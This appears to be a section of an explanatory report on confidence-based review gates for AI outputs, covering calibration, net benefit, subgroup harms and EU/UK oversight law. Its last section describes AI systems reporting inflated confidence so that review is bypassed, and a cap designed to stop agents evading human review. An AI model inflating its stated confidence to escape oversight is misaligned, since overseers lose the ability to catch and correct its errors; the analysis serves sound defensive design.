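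Zhao and colleagues tested their recalibration method on images of skin lesions in seven categories. In one example, a hospital that trusted the original probabilities would have lost much more than it expected. After recalibration, the expected and actual losses almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated sets of costs, though, the decisions improved only slightly. Recalibration mainly made the forecast of losses more accurate, which helps with planning but won't catch many more errors.

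### Cutoffs that allow for miscalibration

An operator may know that the scores are somewhat miscalibrated but not in which direction. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona calculate, for each cutoff, the most net benefit that an operator could miss out on under any pattern of errors that fits a given ECE, *α*. They then choose the cutoff that minimizes this worst-case loss.

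If the threshold is between *α* and 1 − *α*, the best cutoff on the error probability is still the threshold. If the threshold is below *α*, the best cutoff is

$$1 + \alpha - \frac{\alpha}{p_t}$$

or the lowest possible score if that is higher. The formula falls very quickly. With an ECE of 0.052, like gate A's, a threshold of 5% gives a cutoff of 1.2%, and a threshold of 4.9% already gives the lowest possible score. The rule amounts to reviewing nearly everything when the threshold is below the ECE. This is sensible when errors are very expensive, because even a small underestimate of the risk can then do a lot of harm.

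One test of this approach used a model that predicts death after a brain injury, with trial data on 2,159 patients. The model was less well calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, and at some thresholds it was worse for them than using no model. Allowing for an ECE of 0.2 removed the harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, a large allowance made decisions too cautious and reduced net benefit.

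The rule wouldn't help with gate C. Its ECE of 0.034 is below the 5% threshold, so the cutoff stays at 5% and the gate still releases everything. Rothblum and Yona also give a rule based on the largest calibration error at any score. For gate C that error is 0.135, so people would review everything, which saves nothing in the running example. Recalibrating on checked outputs would save 25,000 euros, so a worst-case cutoff is best kept for when no labels are available.

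### Does calibration come first?

Sinha and Pandey (2026) argue in *Knowing What You Know* that a reviewer's value depends mainly on calibration, not on speed, experience or agreement with colleagues, and that the AI system's calibration should decide which outputs people see. Their evidence comes from six months of AI-assisted bookkeeping, with 541,621 reviews by 483 people.

They define a well-calibrated reviewer as one who corrects the system when it is wrong and only then. In the terms used here, that means a high catch rate and a low spoil rate, both clearly valuable. Their data show that behavior alone is a poor guide to quality. Among reviewers who rarely revised their own decisions, the group whose corrections other reviewers usually overturned scored higher on a profile based on speed and consistency. But the researchers count a correction as good if nobody else overturned it, which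 doesn't account for the errors that a reviewer missed.

The claim about the AI system is easier to test. Sinha and Pandey trained a second model to predict whether a reviewer would confirm an output, then sent reviewers the 20% of outputs with the lowest scores. They compared this with sending the 20% with the lowest original confidence:

| Score | AUROC | Share of corrections missed |
|---|---|---|
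| Original confidence | 0.662 | 36.3% |
| Second model | 0.845 | 29.1% |

The second model would find about 190 more errors per 10,000 outputs with the same number of reviews. Sinha and Pandey attribute the difference to calibration and not to the amount of information, but their own results suggest otherwise. Recalibrating the original confidence raised its AUROC only to 0.672. Their gate also selects a fixed share of outputs by rank, and rescaling the confidence hardly changes the ranking. The second model ranked errors better because it used more information, including how often reviewers had confirmed outputs for the same vendor, category and business.

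Kotte (2026) similarly concludes in *UCCI* that calibration, unlike threshold tuning, is worth engineering. The paper studies a system that passes difficult queries from a small language model to a large one. Recalibrating the small model's uncertainty score cut its ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, and the system reduced computing costs by 31% compared with using the large model for everything.

However, Kotte tuned the cutoff on 15,000 labeled queries. The recalibration preserved the order of the scores, apart from some ties, so a cutoff tuned on the original score could have sent almost the same queries to the large model. Some of the methods used for comparison also relied on a different uncertainty signal. The saving is good evidence for selective escalation, but it doesn't show that calibration produced the saving.

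### What low calibration error can establish

A low ECE limits how much money an operator can lose by trusting the scores. A score leads to the wrong review decision only when it and the actual error rate are on opposite sides of the threshold, and the threshold is then closer to the actual rate than the score is. The average loss per output therefore can't exceed *L* × ECE. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes a general version of this limit and notes that it is loose. For gate C, the limit is 34,000 euros and the actual loss is 25,000. For gate A, the limit is 52,000 euros, but the operator who pays 5 euros a review loses nothing.

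The guarantee is also weaker when errors are expensive, because the threshold is then low. The average loss per output can be as large as the cost of a review multiplied by ECE and divided by the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, an ECE of 0.034 allows an average loss of up to 68% of the cost of a review. Keeping that limit below 10% would take an ECE below 0.005. The limit holds only if the operator computes ECE separately for each score, not in wide bins.

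*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes calibration decision loss, the most anyone could lose by trusting the scores in a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. This measure suits a developer better than ECE because it is stated in terms of decisions.

All these limits compare a gate only with the best use of the same scores. Gate B meets them perfectly but still misses the 25,000 euros that gate A saves. The ranking can also get worse while calibration error stays the same. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* cites a study in which this happened to Jev on Indonesian regional languages, so an operator who monitored only ECE would not have noticed the change.

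Calibrated confidence also leaves out how much a reviewer can help with a particular output. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that a system that divides work between a person and a model has to identify where each does better. This gets harder as the person's expertise grows, and becomes impossible when the person relies on information the system can't access.

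Suppose two invoices both have a calibrated error probability of 10%, and a review costs 5 euros. The reviewer knows the first supplier well and catches 90% of the errors in its invoices, but only 20% of those in the second supplier's. If the reviewer spoils no correct invoices, the thresholds are 5.6% and 25%, so only the first invoice is worth reviewing. To see this difference, the operator needs a record of the reviewer's catch rate for each supplier.

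## What does net benefit leave out?

Net benefit adds up gains and losses over many outputs, using the operator's estimate of how much harm an error does. The total can therefore be good even if one error is disastrous or most errors affecting one group of people go uncorrected. The operator still has legal duties however good the total is, and the total stops being valid if the AI system's confidence later becomes inflated.

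### Rare and irreversible harm

The threshold, *c*/*L*, falls in proportion as the error loss grows. Suppose a review costs 5 euros, and a finer score splits gate A's safe group into 3,000 outputs with an error rate of 4%, 3,000 with 0.9% and 2,000 with 0.15%. If the scores are calibrated and reviewers are perfect, the operator should review these numbers of outputs:

| Error loss in euros | Threshold | Outputs to review | Clean audits needed to justify releasing a group |
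|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 2,000 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 8,000 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 10,000 | 600,000 |

When an error costs 10,000 euros, the gate no longer releases anything. Even if some outputs were safe enough to release, the operator would struggle to show it. By the rule of three, showing it takes about 3*L*/*c* audits that find no errors, where *L* is the loss from an error and *c* is the cost of an audit. The audits therefore cost about 3*L* in total, whatever the value of *c*, which is three million euros if an error costs one million.

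Critics of this kind of calculation are often right that nobody can put a price on some harms, such as a child's death, but the operator may not need one. In the table, any error loss above about 3,300 euros leads to reviewing everything. If the operator would accept any number of reviews to prevent one error in a type of action, the threshold is zero and the gate has no role, so that type belongs on a list of actions that always go to a person.

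More seriously, an average can hide a few very harmful errors. In gate A's original safe group, 1.875% of outputs are wrong. Suppose 100 outputs in this group each approve the permanent deletion of a customer's records, and a wrong deletion costs 100,000 euros. The gate releases all 100, so the expected loss is 187,500 euros. An operator who assumed that every error costs 100 euros would still report a saving of 25,000 euros.

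Using the true average loss would cause a different mistake. Across the safe group, that average is about 1,350 euros, which gives a threshold of 0.37%, so the operator would review all 8,000 outputs for 40,000 euros. With separate thresholds for deletions and other outputs, people would review only the 100 deletions, for 500 euros. This rule is also easy to enforce, because software can recognize a deletion without a confidence score.

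A developer with many customers might average net benefit over their thresholds. That average can hide differences in stakes, because a threshold reflects only the ratio of harm to benefit, not the size of either. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) describes two groups of patients, one facing an inconsequential decision and the other a matter of life and death.

An operator may also want to limit the worst outcome, whatever the average. Without review, the chance of at least one wrong deletion among the 100 is about 85%. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, it is still 53%. Reducing it to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.01% per deletion after review, which a single reviewer is unlikely to achieve. Making the action reversible, for instance by keeping deleted records for a month, would be better because it lowers *L* itself.

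Imperfect reviewers need a separate adjustment here. The earlier threshold assumed that spoiling a right output costs as much as releasing a wrong one, but wrongly blocking a deletion may only cause a delay. If the loss from a spoiled output is *K*, review pays when

$$r > \frac{c + sK}{dL + sK}$$

With a catch rate of 60%, a spoil rate of 1%, and losses of *L* = 10,000 euros and *K* = 100 euros, the threshold is 0.1%. Setting both losses to 10,000 euros would raise the threshold to 1.7%, and the operator would release far too many dangerous actions.

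### Who bears the errors

A gate can save money overall while leaving one group of people with most of the remaining errors. Suppose gate A's 10,000 outputs are invoice totals, and a wrong total means that a supplier receives the wrong amount. The system finds small suppliers' invoices harder to read, but its confidence doesn't reflect this:

| | Large suppliers | Small suppliers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
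| Outputs | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Outputs escalated | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs escalated | 270 | 80 | 350 |
| Errors released | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Net benefit of the gate | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Saving from the gate, in euros | 18,500 | 6,500 | 25,000 |
| Saving from reviewing everything, in euros | −10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

Small suppliers send a fifth of the invoices but bear 80% of the released errors. Overall, the gate is better than reviewing every invoice, but it is worse for small suppliers. If reviewers checked all small suppliers' invoices and used the gate for the rest, the total saving would rise to 28,500 euros. In this case, calculating net benefit by group helps both the operator and the small suppliers.

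*Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines SCORE2, which predicts a person's risk of a first cardiovascular event within ten years. At a treatment threshold of 3%, SCORE2's overall net benefit was 0.00092 higher than treating everyone. It was 0.00345 higher for women but 0.00160 lower for men. The researchers chose this threshold to illustrate the conflict between the overall result and the result for men, and they suspect that recalibration would remove it.

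They also show that adding up the groups' net benefits can give the wrong total, because a true positive may be worth more in one group than in another. In trials of cholesterol-lowering treatment, the relative reduction in risk was 28% for men and 15% for women, a ratio of 1.87. If the ratio were above 2.16, treating everyone would do more good in total than using SCORE2, even though SCORE2 has the higher overall net benefit. This reversal can't happen if the model is better for every group. A gate's operator can avoid the problem by using each group's own error loss to convert its net benefit to money before adding.

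Net benefit is also unsuitable for comparing how well off two groups are because, as with two AI systems, it can be higher where there are more errors to catch. In the supplier example, it is higher for small suppliers, although 6% of their invoices end up wrong, against 0.4% for large ones. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct for this by including how common the disease is in each group:

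$$\text{subgroup net benefit} = 1 - \pi + \lambda \times \text{net benefit}$$

Here *π* is the group's disease rate and *λ* is the share of the disease's harm that treatment prevents. For a gate with perfect reviewers, *π* is the group's error rate before review and *λ* is (*L* − *c*)/*L*. The result is 0.986 for large suppliers and 0.933 for small ones, which ranks them correctly.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on models built from UK health data. A diabetes model that left out ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian patients. Including ethnicity raised their subgroup net benefit, and every ethnic group did better than with no treatment. When resources were limited, however, helping the worst-off group reduced the overall benefit. In lung cancer screening with scans for only 3% of people, the choice of policy changed the overall measure by at most 0.8 per 10,000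 people but by 4.2 for the most deprived fifth, so a small overall loss could give that group a larger gain.

All these calculations depend on whose losses *L* includes. If a wrong total costs the operator 20 euros and the supplier 80, an operator that counts only its own loss will set the threshold at 25% instead of 5%, and Gate A would then seem to cost more than it saves.

**Cancers that a gate released.** *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues, November 2026) shows why the overall share of released outputs isn't enough. The study used past images from 811 patients at one Brazilian institute, all diagnosed by biopsy. A model classified each patient's finding as benign or malignant, and a gate deferred the least confident predictions. The researchers had used data from other patients to set the cutoff so that the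 gate would keep at least 90% of predictions.

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 265 | 546 |
| Predictions kept | 221 (83.4%) | 514 (94.1%) |
| Predictions deferred | 44 | 32 |

Cancers made up 33% of the cases but 58% of the deferred ones, so doctors would review a larger share of the cancers than of the benign findings. But the gate did not defer the other 221 cancers, and the model had classified 46 of those as benign. Those patients, 17.4% of everyone with cancer, would have received a confident but wrong benign result.

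The study doesn't weigh the harm of these errors, but its counts put a limit on it. The gate released at most 560 "benign" predictions (514 + 46), so at least 8.2% of them were cancers. By my calculation, releasing them all makes sense only if one missed cancer is less bad than doing about 12 reviews, which few people would accept. The share of cancers would be much lower in ordinary screening, where cancer is far rarer than among patients who need a biopsy.

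Nazarov and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each diagnosis. A live gate can't use the diagnosis, because nobody knows it yet, but it can use a stricter cutoff for "benign" predictions. Nazarov and colleagues also mention conformal risk control, a framework for setting formal limits on a chosen risk. The study's cutoff controlled only the workload, but an operator could use this framework to limit the share of cancers that the gate releases as benign.

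### Legal duties of human oversight

Some laws require human involvement whether or not it saves money. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended in July 2026).

The article requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" but doesn't require a person to check every output, which seems to leave room for a confidence gate. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, whatever the system's confidence score. EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

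These duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system on the market before its start date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

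Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, as Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* explains. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

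This is a problem for a confidence gate because every output it releases is a solely automated decision. If a bank used gate A for loan applications, 8,000 of 10,000 applicants would get a decision that no person had reviewed. Unless an exception applied, the bank couldn't justify this by the gate's net benefit.

The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) reported that a draft by the Council of the EU appeared to have dropped them. The Council was still revising its text in late May (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). In October, Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) still described Article 22's restriction as current and linked it to an 825 million euro fine on Uber.

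The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with the looser Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new articles apply to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. They generally allow significant automated decisions if the organization provides safeguards, but keep stricter limits for sensitive data.

A reviewer's presence alone doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* distinguishes a reviewer who has the discretion to change a decision from one who rubber-stamps it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* adds that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. The details may still change, because the UK regulator, the ICO, consulted on draft guidance in March 2026, and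 its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming" in November. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organizations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

Where the law requires a person to consider every case, net benefit can still help decide how thoroughly. Suppose a full review costs 5 euros and catches every error, while a two-minute check costs 1 euro and catches half of them. Upgrading to a full review costs 4 euros and prevents an expected loss of 50*r* euros, so it pays when *r* is above 8%. Gate A's risky group qualifies and its safe group doesn't:

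| Policy | Cost of reviews | Loss from remaining errors | Total in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of everything | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Short check of everything | 10,000 | 25,000 | 35,000 |
| Full review of the risky group, short check of the rest | 18,000 | 7,500 | 25,500 |
| Full review of the risky group, no review of the rest | 10,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |

The cheapest policy that includes a person in every case costs only 500 euros more than the gate alone. But the saving is real only if the short check meets the legal standard, which a low price doesn't establish. The reviewer needs the relevant information, the authority to disagree and enough time to use both.

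A measured catch rate would be useful evidence here, though none of these laws sets a minimum. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but reviewers can be aware of it and still miss most errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of this bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce.

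### Inflated confidence

A gate that uses the AI system's own confidence depends on the system reporting low confidence when its outputs may be wrong. Suppose an update makes the system state 99% confidence in every output of gate A's risky group. The review queue empties, all 500 errors take effect, and the gate saves nothing. Yet the update looks like a success, because the records show fewer errors and lower costs. The operator would discover the problem only through random audits or complaints.

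Calboreanu (2026), in *LATTICE*, describes a safeguard for AI agents that act on their own. In this design, one component plans an action and reports a confidence, *c*ₚ. A separate component, which the planner can't alter, calculates a maximum confidence from features of the action. The gate uses the lower of the two:

$$c_{\text{eff}} = \min(c_p,\; c_{\text{cap}})$$

The cap depends on whether the action is irreversible, whether the agent has done anything similar before, and how much access the tool has. It also depends on effects on other groups of agents and on missing safeguards, such as a plan for undoing the action. If the cap is below the agent's stated confidence, the system sends the action to human review. An agent that claims 99% confidence in an unprecedented, irreversible action would therefore still have to wait for a person.

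Calboreanu's tests give a good reason not to rely on stated confidence alone. With planners from four families of language models, a gate that used only a confidence threshold let through between 3% and 99.8% of unsafe actions, depending on the planner. If an operator changed models without retesting the gate, that share could go from one extreme to the other.

The evidence for the cap itself is weaker. In a constructed stress test without the cap, the system let 57.1% of high-consequence actions proceed without review when the planner's reported confidence was honest, and 71.4% when it was inflated. With the cap, it let none proceed. But in the main evaluation of 4,000 runs, the cap made no difference because other rules and cautious thresholds already stopped every unsafe action. Those settings also let no action proceed automatically, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the design can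 release safe actions while stopping unsafe ones.

Calboreanu also says that the confidence score sorts actions and is not a calibrated estimate of risk, so an operator shouldn't compare it directly with *c*/*L*. The cap is closer to a mandatory review list, and the operator can test it like any other review rule. If it adds 500 reviews at 5 euros each, it costs 2,500 euros, a small fraction of what preventing one wrong deletion would save.

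A cap on confidence does nothing about confident errors in ordinary, reversible actions, such as the 150 errors that gate A released. The operator still needs random audits to find them.
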